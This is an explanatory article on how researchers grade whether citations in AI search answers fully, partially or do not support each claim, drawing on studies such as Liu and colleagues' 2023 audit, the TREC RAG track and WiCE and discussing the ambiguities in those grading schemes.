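# Grading whether a citation fully, partially or does not support a generated claim, and what the grades show about AI search

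## What it means for a citation to support a claim

A generative search engine answers a query in its own words from web pages it retrieves, and cites those pages in the text. Katharine Miller, in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), describes it as a cross between a traditional search engine and a language model like ChatGPT, in which ordinary search finds websites and a language model then writes a reply from them. Examples include Perplexity and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results.

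Citations let a reader check an answer only if the cited pages contain the information in it. Researchers test this by pairing each sentence of an answer with each page it cites and grading the pair as full support, partial support or no support. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences examined. Google counted more than 2.5 billion people a month using AI Overviews by June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

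### One answer, three citations

Liu and colleagues print a short answer in which all three grades occur. It responds to a query about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. The first sentence describes the telescope's purpose and has no citation. The second credits Webb with the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet that orbits another star) and with an image of the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region in the Eagle Nebula. It cites a NASA page and a CNN page. The last sentence describes plans to study the next object that arrives from interstellar space and cites another NASA page.

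The unit that graders work on is the statement, usually one sentence of the answer. The text that a citation points to is the cited passage. In the study by Liu and colleagues this was a whole web page; some later studies use extracts of about ten sentences. Each pair of statement and cited passage gets one support label:

- Full support: the cited passage backs all the information in the statement.
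- Partial support: the cited passage backs some of the information in the statement but not the rest.
- No support: the cited passage backs no part of the statement.

In the Webb answer, the page about interstellar objects fully supports the statement that cites it, since it describes a team's plan to observe such an object with Webb's infrared instruments. The CNN page only partially supports its sentence, because it covers Webb's new picture of the Pillars of Creation but not the exoplanet.

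The remaining NASA page does not support the claim, though a hurried reader would accept it. It reports that researchers used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. This matches the answer on the telescope, the kind of object and even the mention of a "first", but the answer credits Webb with photographing a planet, which is different from confirming that one exists. Liu and colleagues remark that a user with little background knowledge, which is presumably why they asked, will struggle to spot the problem.

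"No support" therefore covers near misses like this one, pages on unrelated subjects, and pages that contradict the statement.

When a statement has several citations, graders also judge whether the citations together fully support it. This judgement, called joint support, is either yes or no. The exoplanet sentence fails because neither of its two cited pages contains a direct image of an exoplanet.

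### Verifiability and truth

A support label bears on verifiability, which means that a reader can check every statement in an answer against its citations. It does not record whether the statement is true, since a citation can support a false statement or fail to support a true one.

A citation can fail to fully support a claim that is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about which musical contains the song "You'll Never Walk Alone". The answer, the 1945 Rodgers and Hammerstein musical *Carousel*, was correct. Its source was a passage about Liverpool Football Club, whose fans sing the song as an anthem. The passage names the musical and its writers but not the year, so graders marked the answer as not attributable to its source. On the three-level scale it would get partial support.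 A person wrote the answer, and Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the writer may have seen the year somewhere else. They found the same problem in a news summary that placed Blackpool at the bottom of its football league. The original article did not mention the league position, perhaps because the journalist assumed that sports readers already knew it.

A false claim can also be fully supported by its citation. In May 2024 an AI Overview gave a serious answer to the query "How many rocks should I eat?" In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain recalls that it recommended at least one small rock per day and attributed the advice to geologists at Berkeley. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, the answer came from satire that a geological software firm had republished on its website. Almost nobody else had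 written on the subject, and the Overview "faithfully linked" to the page. A grader who compared such an answer with such a page would have to mark it as fully supported.

In early 2026 Germain deliberately created such a case by posting an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the reporter in first place, on a personal website. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating it. A grader would again be right to give a grade of full support to an accurate repetition that linked to the page.

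There is a good reason to grade support rather than truth. Liu and colleagues point out that deciding whether a statement is true is hard for all but the simplest claims. Deciding whether a given text supports it takes only the statement and the text. The reader can then open the source and decide whether to trust it. Anyone who opened the hot dog page would see that the journalist had ranked himself first on his own list.

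A citation lets readers check a claim only if they open it. Liu and colleagues worry that users may not, since the answers look helpful and sound confident, and Germain thinks that most people now take the answer at face value. If so, good citations mainly protect the minority who check them. Germain also describes links to pages that don't contain the information at all, which is the failure that support labels can catch.

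### Wikipedia and the "according to" test

Liu and colleagues took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, where it is the name of a core policy. Under that policy, editors may not add something, even if they are sure it is true, unless a reliable source has already published it. An earlier version of the policy put this as "verifiability, not truth". The editor who adds the material is responsible for providing an inline citation to a reliable source that "directly supports" it, meaning that the information is explicitly present in the source. Editors can tag a citation that doesn't support its sentence as "failed verification", which is close to a grader's label of no support.

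Wikipedia's rule requires a source to back the text and to be reliable. Support grading keeps only the first requirement. Satire would fail on reliability, and so would Germain's ranking, since the policy largely excludes personal websites, but a support grader can't reject either for being unreliable. Liu and colleagues are stricter than Wikipedia about which statements need a citation. Wikipedia requires inline citations for quotations and for material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, whereas Liu and colleagues want one for every statement about the outside world, however obvious.

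The policy leaves editors to judge what "directly supports" means in each case. Rashkin and colleagues at Google Research turned that judgement into a defined test called "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the source text that the system supplies with it, if a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

Most of the definition deals with what *s* is. In Rashkin and colleagues' running example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies that he was 25 years old. Nobody can check that reply without knowing who "he" is and which moment is in question, so the grader first uses the earlier conversation to expand it into a sentence that stands on its own, "George Harrison was 25 years old when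 *Wonderwall Music* was released." Rashkin and colleagues call this expanded version the explicature, a term from linguistics. A reply cannot pass if it is too garbled or ambiguous to expand, or if it expands into a question.

The grader then reads the source, in this case a paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph does not include his age, but the grader can fairly say that according to this paragraph Harrison was 25 when the album came out, because working that out takes only subtraction. The test therefore allows a modest inference, which Wikipedia's phrase "explicitly present" does not obviously allow. Graders often disagree about how much inference is too much.

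Rashkin and colleagues split the task into two steps. Graders first saw the system's output and any earlier conversation, with the source hidden, and answered whether they could understand all of the output. They then saw the source and answered whether it fully supported *all* of the information. The order matters because a reader who can see the source tends to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out without noticing. The instructions called for a "no" if the output had misleading wording, missing context, a slightly altered detail or even one unsupported phrase.

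Liu and colleagues used this test for their yes-or-no judgement of joint support, and advised their graders to put "according to the citation" in front of a statement and check whether the result was accurate. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave nearly the same advice to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used as an automatic grader.

### Why single citations got a middle grade

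Rashkin and colleagues chose a yes-or-no question to simplify a difficult task for graders. They acknowledged that some uses might need a finer measure, and grading citations one at a time turned out to need one.

Liu and colleagues use a sentence about cycling to show why a citation may need a grade between "yes" and "no". The sentence lists two health benefits, improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol, with a citation after each. One cited page covers only cardiovascular health and the other only cholesterol, so neither supports the whole sentence, but together they do. A careful human writer might well cite them this way, yet a yes-or-no grader would have to give each the same mark as an irrelevant page. Liu and colleagues did not want to penalise a system for drawing on several sources, so they added partial support for a citation that supports some of the statement but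 not all of it. They kept the yes-or-no grade for joint support, which is judged on all the citations together and so does not have this problem.

The cycling pages and the CNN page in the Webb answer are all graded as partial support. The cycling pages together support their whole sentence, so the reader can check all of it, but neither page cited in the Webb sentence supports the detail about an exoplanet photograph. Only the judgement of joint support distinguishes the two cases. Someone who sees only the individual labels cannot tell whether "partial" marks a sensible division of support between sources or an invented detail, and much of the later disagreement about scoring stems from this ambiguity.

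### The audit and the TREC evaluations

Most of the human grades come from two bodies of work. One is an audit by Liu and colleagues at Stanford University. Between late February and late March 2023, they collected answers from four commercial systems (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat), testing each on 1,450 queries that ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, did the grading.

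The other is TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which began in 1992. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, sponsors it with the Department of Defense. According to NIST's *About TREC*, NIST supplies documents and questions, participants run their own systems on them and submit the output, NIST judges it, and a workshop ends the round. Each round has several tracks, each with its own task.

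The most relevant track is RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves passages and a language model writes an answer from them. In 2024, NIST's graders and GPT-4o both labelled answers from 45 submissions on 36 queries, and Thakur and colleagues compared their labels. The 2025 round again used both NIST graders and an automatic grader, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a separate track that used the same three levels of support for reports that cite documents in several languages.

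The RAG track ran again in 2026, and its results also use the labels "full" and "partial support". *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), a paper by a participating team, explains that a model assigned these labels to items on a scoring rubric. Because the labels don't grade citations, they shouldn't be compared with the figures from 2024 and 2025.

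## Preparing an answer for grading

Before grading an answer, researchers have to divide it into units, decide which units need a citation, match citations to units, and choose how much of each source the grader will read. Each choice can change the support labels even when the answer and its sources stay the same.

### Sentences or smaller claims

Liu and colleagues graded whole sentences, as does the RAG track at TREC. But a sentence often contains several claims. "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two, and a source might support only one. Liu and colleagues saw this problem but still graded whole sentences, because linguistics has no clear definition of a claim and other researchers can easily reproduce a division into sentences.

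Even this unit can contain more than one sentence. TREC requires participating teams to divide up their own answers, and Thakur and colleagues print a unit with two full sentences, one about Taylor Swift's break-up with the actor Jake Gyllenhaal and the other about her easier relationships with people closer to her own age.

Longer units produce more partial labels. Suppose a sentence makes *k* claims and the cited passage backs each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The sentence has full support if the passage backs every claim, which has probability 0.8^*k*, and no support if the passage backs none, which has probability 0.2^*k*. Otherwise, it has partial support.

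| Claims in the sentence | Full support | Partial support | No support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 48% | 0.8% |

The citations are equally good in every row, supporting 80% of the claims on average. A system that puts one claim in each sentence gets full support for 80% of its sentences, while one that puts three claims in each sentence gets full support for only about half. The second system also has almost no sentences labeled "no support", so it looks worse when graders count fully supported sentences but better when they count unsupported ones.

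*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite, suggests that the assumption of independence is wrong. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, split each sentence into about three subclaims, following six worked examples and the instruction "Segment the following sentence into individual facts". Crowd workers graded each subclaim as supported, partially supported or not supported. *WiCE* labels a whole sentence supported if all its subclaims were supported, not supported if none had any support, and partially supported otherwise.

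In the development set, 55.8% of subclaims had full support, 18.2% had partial support and 25.9% had none. The same judgements gave figures of 33.0%, 54.7% and 12.3% for sentences, so partial support was the rarest label for subclaims but the most common for sentences.

Every sentence in the dataset has at least two subclaims, because Kamoi and colleagues dropped those that GPT-3.5 didn't split. If the subclaims were independent, at most 31% of sentences (0.558 squared) would have full support and at most 7% (0.259 squared) would have none. Both actual figures are higher, so subclaims in the same sentence tend to be supported or unsupported together, presumably because a page on the right subject covers several of them. The table above therefore somewhat overstates how many partial labels long sentences produce. The WiCE percentages don't describe Wikipedia as a whole, since Kamoi and colleagues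 also removed sentences that a model could easily verify, and kept only 16.3% of the original set.

Splitting a sentence into subclaims can also introduce errors. Crowd workers checked the subclaims for 700 sentences and found that 92.3% of the sets covered everything in the original sentence. One of the faulty sets came from a sentence saying that Elisabeth Murdoch set up a production company after she quit as a broadcaster. One subclaim covered the company and the other covered her quitting, but neither kept the word "after". A page that gave the events in the opposite order would fully support both subclaims but contradict the sentence.

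There is also no agreed point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, with ChatGPT usually producing more. Automatic methods differ far more from each other. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares several on the same sentences from biographies written by Perplexity. FActScore, an older method, produced 10.8 subclaims per sentence, DyDecomp produced 1.6, and the paper's own method produced 2.4. Some of FActScore's subclaims were as trivial as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Across six tests, fact-checking scored about 66 out of 100 on macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure, with either FActScore or DyDecomp, and 72 with the new method.

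It is not clear whether splitting a claim into subclaims makes grading more accurate. Kamoi and colleagues found that it improved automatic checking in nine of ten comparisons. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised models, at two to four times the cost. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped when each subclaim came with its own evidence but made little difference on the same data when they all shared the same evidence, which may explain why the earlier findings differ. Subclaims in citation grading usually share one cited passage, so the gain in accuracy may be small. Splitting would still show the reader which part of a sentence failed, which a partial label does not show.

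*Dr.Credit* (2026) compromises between grading whole claims and grading their parts separately. Its prompt tells an automatic grader to break a claim into its factual propositions, check each against the source, and then give the whole claim a single label of full, partial or no support. One of its example claims is that "A" launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. If the source confirms only the launch, the grader should label the claim partially supported.

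### Which statements need a citation

Graders in the 2023 audit first unticked the sentences in each answer that needed no citation. Few sentences qualified, because Liu and colleagues required a citation for every statement about the external world. Their guidelines give "The sky is blue" as an example of a statement that needs one, along with "The moon landing was staged", which is false but still checkable. They also include an exact figure for how many breaths the basketball player LeBron James took in February 2023, which probably nobody knows but somebody could in principle have counted.

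The exceptions are sentences that assert nothing about the world, such as questions, commands, hypothetical statements ("Robots rule the earth", in a passage set in the year 2300) and anything the speaker reports about itself. "I believe that the moon landing was staged" needs no citation, but "The moon landing was staged" does. The software automatically kept in any sentence that already had a citation.

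Liu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a system can get obvious things wrong, and that what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. The rule also means that graders don't have to guess what readers already know.

TREC's RAG track is even stricter and counts any sentence without a citation as having no support. The answer about Taylor Swift opens with the claim that her age "has significantly influenced her relationships". This sentence has no citation, so it counts as having no support, even though the sentences after it give examples and cite passages for them.

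*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) proposes that introductions, background that restates the user's request, and summaries of other cited sentences should need no citation, and that a report should be scored as if these sentences were absent. Some later prompts for automatic graders make similar exemptions. The one in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) exempts transitions as well, and the one in *AstaBench* (2025) skips high-level introductory sentences. Wikipedia's practice is looser in another way. *Citation Needed* (2019), a study of how its editors use references, lists common knowledge as a reason for not citing, so a statement that the sky is blue would need no citation.

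The objection is convincing for a sentence that only repeats the question. It is weaker for summaries, because a summary can go beyond the sentences it summarises, and if summaries are exempt, nobody checks whether they do. The Swift answer cites passages about age gaps with particular boyfriends. The claim that her age has significantly influenced her relationships in general is broader, and a reader might reasonably want a source for it.

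*CiteEval* (2025) decides whether a statement is eligible for citation grading by where its content came from. Statements drawn from the retrieved pages are eligible, and those drawn from the user's query, the rest of the answer or the model's own memory are classed as "not applicable". The exemption for memory is hard to reconcile with verifiability. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, the claims that no retrieved page backed scored lowest for factual accuracy. Many of these claims probably came from the models' memory, so readers most need to check them.

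### Which citation belongs to which statement

Liu and colleagues assign each citation to the whole sentence in which it appears. In their example, "Blueberries, cherries, and grapes grow on trees", there is a citation after each fruit and a fourth at the end, and all four count as citations for the whole sentence. A page that discusses only cherries can therefore give partial support at most, even though the system placed its citation directly after "cherries".

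A citation that follows several sentences is harder to match to the claims it is meant to support. A sample answer in the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* has three sentences about inclusion in sport with one citation at the end, which might cover all three sentences or only the last. TREC's graders don't have to decide, because the teams submit a file that links each sentence to its citations. Researchers who copy answers from a commercial search engine usually have only the printed markers.

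Under the audit's rule, the citation would belong only to the last sentence, and the first two would have none. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, instead apply a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it as well, arguing that language models usually cite this way. The prompt in *AstaBench* likewise lets consecutive sentences share citations, as academic writers do. Sharing lets the earlier sentences count as supported, but it also tests the cited page against claims that the system may not have meant it to support. *DEER* (2025) distinguishes these cases by recording whether a claim's citation is in the same sentence, elsewhere in the same section or paragraph, or in an earlier one.

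The choice of which citations to check for each claim affects many labels. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that the citation right after a claim was the most common source of support, but a substantial share of claims were supported only by a citation elsewhere in the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages the system found but never cited. Checking more of the answer's citations can't help with those claims, because the reader doesn't get links to the pages.

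### Whole pages and extracts

Graders in the audit opened each cited web page and searched it for support. If they found any, they copied the fewest sentences that justified their label. If the link was dead or led to a paywall, they could mark the page as inaccessible. Searching for support can take a lot of work. In WiCE, the material cited for a Wikipedia sentence averaged about 120 sentences, and only about three of them contained the support.

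TREC's graders read much less, because systems retrieve and cite short extracts rather than full documents. The organisers cut about 11 million web documents into 113.5 million extracts of ten sentences, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. Neighbouring extracts overlap by five sentences.

A grader is less likely to overlook something in a short extract. But if the evidence is further down the same page, the grader will mark the statement as unsupported, even though a reader who clicked through could have found it. Grading against an extract is a fair test of whether a system stuck to the text it cited, but it is probably too harsh a measure of what a reader could verify on the open web.

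Other evaluations give the grader different amounts of the source. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, graders judge sentences against whole news articles, which average 3,100 characters in English and can run to 24,000. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters when a model checks whether it is on the right topic. Under the *AstaBench* prompt, a grader that has only a paper's title should count the citation as supporting if the title suggests that the paper is relevant. This tests relevance rather than support, so the NASA page about Webb's first confirmed exoplanet would pass on its title.

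### All citations or only the first

Liu and colleagues had graders check every citation. In 2024, TREC allowed up to 20 citations per sentence, but its graders checked only the first.

Thakur and colleagues say they had one citation per sentence checked on many queries, rather than many citations per sentence on a few queries, because of their budget. If sentences had three citations on average, checking all of them would have cut the 36 queries to about 12 for the same money. A ranking of systems based on 12 queries could easily reflect the choice of queries more than the quality of the systems. The 2025 track also had one citation checked per sentence.

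The Swift answer shows the drawback of this choice. One sentence says that her relationship with the musician John Mayer suffered from their 11-year age gap and his reputation as a playboy, and that she felt taken advantage of. It cites three passages. The first mentions the age gap and the reputation, and the human grader graded it as partial support, presumably because it doesn't mention how she felt. Either of the other two might mention that, but the grader did not check them for this sentence. The same would happen with Liu and colleagues' sentence about cycling.

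Checking only the first citation makes it impossible to judge whether several citations together support a claim. It also makes the label depend on citation order. Putting the best source second would worsen a system's label, but adding 19 irrelevant citations after a good first one would not.

The RAGTIME organisers planned to grade every pair of sentence and citation, which required 25,032 labels, compared with the 10,907 that human graders produced for the 2024 RAG track. Because of an error in sending out the work, people supplied only 17,071 of the RAGTIME labels, and the organisers used a language model, GPT-5 Mini, to fill in the rest.

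## Choosing between full, partial and no support

Once each citation is paired with a statement, the grader gives the pair a support label. Liu and colleagues published the guidelines that graders had to read for the 2023 audit.

### From statement to label

The grader first works out what the statement claims, using the user's query and the rest of the answer but ignoring the citations. The guidelines give the example of an answer about the prologue of *The Canterbury Tales*. Its first sentence gives the number of characters who travel to Canterbury as 32. The next begins "This includes the narrator, the host, and the Canon's yeoman" and adds that they join the group later. The grader needs the first sentence to know what "this" and "the group" refer to, and can then read the second as a claim that the 32 travellers include these three people, who join the others later.

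Rashkin and colleagues hid the source from their graders during this step, while the audit only told graders to ignore it. Some statements make no sense even in context. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks how many championships Michael Jordan won and gets the reply "it is the best team in the NBA".

Next, the grader opens the cited page and applies the "according to" test by asking whether it is accurate to say that, according to this page, 32 characters make the journey to Canterbury. The test covers all the information in the statement. Under the guidelines, graders should read as if they were proofreading, because small errors can be easy to miss in a fluent answer.

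The grader then picks one of six options. Three are the support labels. The other three are for a page the grader cannot open, a page that both supports and refutes the statement, and a statement too unclear to judge.

Finally, a grader who has chosen full or partial support copies out the few sentences that justify the choice, or leaves the box empty if the support comes from a picture or the article as a whole. Copying the sentences makes the grader point to specific evidence that anyone can check later. A label of no support comes with no such evidence, so a careful search that found nothing looks the same as a hasty one. Graders took about four minutes on average for a whole answer with citations, including rating its style and usefulness, which isn't long if the answer cites several web pages.

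### Missing details

Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) used the audit's labels to test automatic graders in *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*. In one example, a sentence describes Macquarie Island as the most humid place in Australia and places it in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The first page cited supports the humidity claim but not the location, and the human grader chose partial support.

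This follows the definition, since part of the information is missing from the page. A more lenient grader could argue for full support because the user asked about humidity and can find the island on a map. But graders would then have to decide which details matter, and they would probably disagree.

The missing detail can be as small as one word. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a system answers that the New York subway opened in "late 1904", but the source gives only "1904". The answer fails their yes-or-no test but gets partial support on the three-level scale, like the sentence about Macquarie Island.

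*MedCite* (2025), which evaluates medical answers against the abstracts of the papers they cite, has a slightly different rule. A citation fully supports a statement only if it directly addresses and explicitly supports all the "key terms and concepts". The word "key" gives graders some discretion, since one could argue that "late" is not a key term in an answer about the year the subway opened.

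### Conclusions that the passage only implies

George Harrison's age, which a grader can work out from two dates, is a fairly easy case of inference. Rashkin and colleagues also give a harder one, the statement that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The source gives 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*.

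The sum is correct, but a grader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three running times are for the theatrical editions, since the source specifies this only for the first film. One grader might give full support, because the source contains all three running times and most people know the films. Another might object that the source contains neither the total nor any mention of a trilogy. Partial support is not much help, because a grader who rejects the inference has no obvious part of "558 minutes" to call supported. Graders who disagree about an inference can therefore split between full support and no support.

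Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a similar difference between their grade and GPT-4's in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*. Microsoft's New Bing was asked when the video game *GTA 6* would come out, and answered that the game's maker, Rockstar Games, had not officially announced a date. The source predicted a release in late 2024 and noted that there was "no official confirmation". Yue and colleagues judged that the source fully supported the answer. GPT-4 graded it differently on the grounds that the source did not confirm any official announcement from Rockstar, but the answer was that there had been none.

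A grade can also depend on text elsewhere on the page. One statement in the audit was that some people think performance-enhancing drugs should be allowed in sport. The human grader marked it as fully supported by a page arguing that children who train as professional athletes should be allowed to take "the same drugs". Zhang and colleagues point out that the quoted sentence doesn't specify which drugs, though a grader with the whole page could presumably find out. A strict grader might still object that the sentence is about child athletes and would allow the drugs only if they are no more dangerous than the training.

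Grading instructions differ on how much inference to allow. *VetScore* (2026), an evaluation of answers to veterinary questions, accepts any claim that a grader can reasonably infer from the cited extracts. *MedCite* requires explicit support. Rashkin and colleagues borrow a test from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network, and ask whether the source's writer would accept the statement as an accurate account of the source.

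That test works quite well on a disputed sentence from TREC. The answer claims that as Taylor Swift matured, she became less naive and "more discerning in her romantic choices". The cited passage quotes someone saying she was inexperienced when Jake Gyllenhaal broke her heart, "but now she's way less naive". The human grader graded this as no support, and GPT-4o graded it as partial support. Partial support seems right, because the person quoted would surely accept "less naive" but might not recognise the part about discerning choices.

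### Passages on the same topic

An answer in the audit listed treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome, including wrist splinting. According to Zhang and colleagues, the cited text was similar in meaning to the statement but did not mention specific treatments such as splinting. The human grader judged that the citation did not support the statement, while an automatic metric gave a score that suggested partial support.

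Partial support requires the passage to back some of the information in the statement, so being on the same subject is not enough. The automatic score is still understandable, since a passage on the right subject seems better than one on the wrong subject. If the passage had established that the syndrome can be treated in several ways, a grader could defend partial support. A grader who is unsure can try to copy out a sentence from the passage that backs part of the statement, and choose no support if there isn't one.

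The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* has a clearer case. Its sample passage is about college scholarships, racial integration and business in sport, and one answer sentence is about how COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship. Both are about sport and money, but the passage doesn't mention the pandemic, and the sentence is labeled "no support".

### Summarising sentences

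The same TREC passage is graded as full support for a much broader sentence, which describes the societal impact of sports as "multi-faceted" and lists athlete compensation, inclusion, cultural influence and business. This grade is defensible because the passage addresses most of these subjects, but a strict grader could question whether it discusses cultural influence. The TREC 2025 overview uses this passage to illustrate relevance grading and does not list cultural influence among the topics the passage covers.

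The passage only partially supports a more specific sentence, which claims that events such as Jackie Robinson breaking baseball's racial barrier still resonate and that racial inequality remains a concern. The passage mentions both Robinson's entry into baseball and soccer's struggle with racism "to this day", so it arguably matches this sentence more closely than the broad one.

Vague sentences are easier to support because they claim less. The four subjects in the broad sentence also come almost word for word from the user's query, so the user learns very little from it. This is only one example, but it suggests that a system could get better labels by writing vaguer sentences.

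### Dead links and unusable sources

In the annotations released after the audit, a page that the grader could not open counts as no support. This makes sense for readers, who can't check a claim against a dead link, but it may penalize a system for citing a page that supported the statement and has since disappeared. Paywalled pages are even harder to grade, because subscribers could check the claim and other readers could not.

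*InsightRAG* (2026), which checks the references in machine-written surveys of research, likewise marks a reference as unsupported if it cannot verify that reference. Rashkin and colleagues instead let graders flag items they could not fairly judge, and left flagged items out of the scores. Reasons for flagging included corrupted text, a table of chemical reactions that only an expert could interpret, and a source too vague to use. One vague source, for a question about the Hero Golf Challenge, gave a venue for "the event" without naming it.

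In one set of conversations about facts from Wikipedia, between 4% and 8.5% of replies were flagged, depending on the system. Counting them all as failures would noticeably lower a system's score. TREC largely avoids this problem because its systems cite passages from a stored collection.

### What the grader already knows

Graders sometimes already know the answer. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a reply stated that the musician John Mayer created the Back to You Fund in 2002, but the source attributed the fund to "mayer", with no first name. The ordinary graders accepted the reply as supported. Two of the researchers, acting as expert graders, did not, because the source might be about another Mayer.

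The experts' reading seems too strict here, since the same passage mentions that the foundation auctions "exclusive john mayer items". But their worry is reasonable in general, because a grader who knows who Mayer dated will recognise him from the passage and can label it differently from a grader who has never heard of him.

A grader's own knowledge can distort a label in either direction. The grader may fill a gap in the source from memory, which Thakur and colleagues suspect happened at TREC, or may deny that a source supports a claim because the source is wrong. Under the instructions in *VetScore*, a true claim that the extracts do not support gets a "no", and a claim that they do support gets a "yes" even if the grader suspects the source is mistaken.

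*InsightRAG* tells its automatic grader not to use any outside knowledge. Nobody could follow this rule literally, because even adding up the three film lengths requires knowing which films belong to the trilogy. A more realistic rule would let graders use outside knowledge to understand the source but not to supply facts that it lacks.

### Contradiction

In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks who has won the most MVP awards in basketball's All-Star Game. The answer names six players and credits each with four awards. According to the source, this is right for Bob Pettit and Kobe Bryant, but the other four players won only three each.

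In the paper on the audit, Liu and colleagues grade a citation as partial support when the page supports some of the statement and either omits or contradicts the rest. The basketball answer would get partial support. They grade a page that contradicts the whole statement as no support, the same grade they give an irrelevant page.

Their graders, however, used guidelines that were worded differently. For partial support, the guidelines mention only information that is missing from the page. Contradictions had a separate option, "Citation Has Support but also Refutes Statement". A grader could reasonably have picked this option for the basketball answer, since the source supports two names and refutes four. The released annotations count that option as no support, so the same judgement could be partial support under the paper's definition but no support in the data.

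The released annotations also word the option differently, as a page that "completely supports but also refutes" the statement. That wording describes a page that contradicts itself, for example by giving one figure in the headline and another in the text. Graders who saw that wording would probably have chosen partial support for the basketball answer. The effect on the audit's results depends on how often graders used the option.

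TREC defines no support as a cited passage that is "completely irrelevant" and does not support any part of the sentence. This definition fits poorly when the passage is relevant but contradicts the sentence. In an example from Yue and colleagues, New Bing answered that German unemployment in 2020 was 4.31%, up 1.17% from the year before, but the page it cited gave 3.81%, up 0.67%.

That page is highly relevant, so "completely irrelevant" is wrong. A grader would probably still choose no support as the closest fit, because the page doesn't support the figures. But it does support the claim that unemployment rose, and a grader who takes "completely irrelevant" literally could use this to justify partial support. The wording might therefore lead graders to give some contradictions a higher grade.

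Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades, but their prompt for GPT-4o left the word "irrelevant" out of the definition of "no support". The definitions given to the model and to the human graders therefore differed slightly in how they treated citations that contradict the claim. The TREC 2025 overview keeps "completely irrelevant" in its definition.

It is also unclear how far apart two numbers must be to contradict each other. In another of Yue and colleagues' examples, an answer gave the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as $131,930, and the source gave $132,147. They labelled this a contradiction, but GPT-4 accepted the answer because the figures were very close. They differ by less than 0.2%, which would probably not matter to someone considering a job offer. But a salary given to the nearest ten dollars leads readers to expect the same figure in the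 source, and a grader who allows small differences needs a rule for how large a difference to accept.

A single label of "no support" covers both pages that contradict a statement and pages that don't address it, though the two affect readers differently. A reader who opens a page that contradicts the statement can spot the problem at once, but if the page doesn't address the statement, the reader still doesn't know whether it is true. For readers who don't open the page, a contradiction is more dangerous because the system's own source is evidence that the statement is false.

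### What partial support covers

A passage partially supports a statement if it backs some but not all of what the statement says. If a statement makes *k* separate claims and the passage either backs each one or doesn't, there are 2^*k* possible patterns. One is full support, one is no support, and the other 2^*k* − 2 are partial support. That is 6 of 8 patterns for a statement with three claims, and 62 of 64 for the list of six basketball players.

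The subway answer is near the top of this range because only one word is wrong. Zhang and colleagues print a sentence from the audit that is near the bottom: "Love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership". The evidence is a remark that "growing to love the real person and accepting who they are" can make a wonderful difference in a relationship. The human grader chose partial support, but no support would be at least as easy to defend, because "growing to love" someone means coming to love them gradually, not that love leads to growth, and nothing in the quotation is about ownership.

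Some schemes also use partial support for statements that are too strong. *Peerify* (2026), which tests whether the claims in peer reviews match the paper under review, gives the example of a reviewer who writes that a method outperforms all the methods it was compared with, when the paper shows that it outperforms only most of them. *Peerify* labels this claim partially supported, although strictly speaking the paper contradicts it. *InsightRAG* also counts claims that overstate their source as partially supported, and *SemanticCite* (2025) does the same for claims that oversimplify a finding or leave out an important caveat.

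The sentence about Macquarie Island includes a location that its source doesn't mention, and an editor could fix it by deleting the location or citing a second page for it. An overstated claim has no separate unsupported part to delete, so the editor has to weaken the whole claim.

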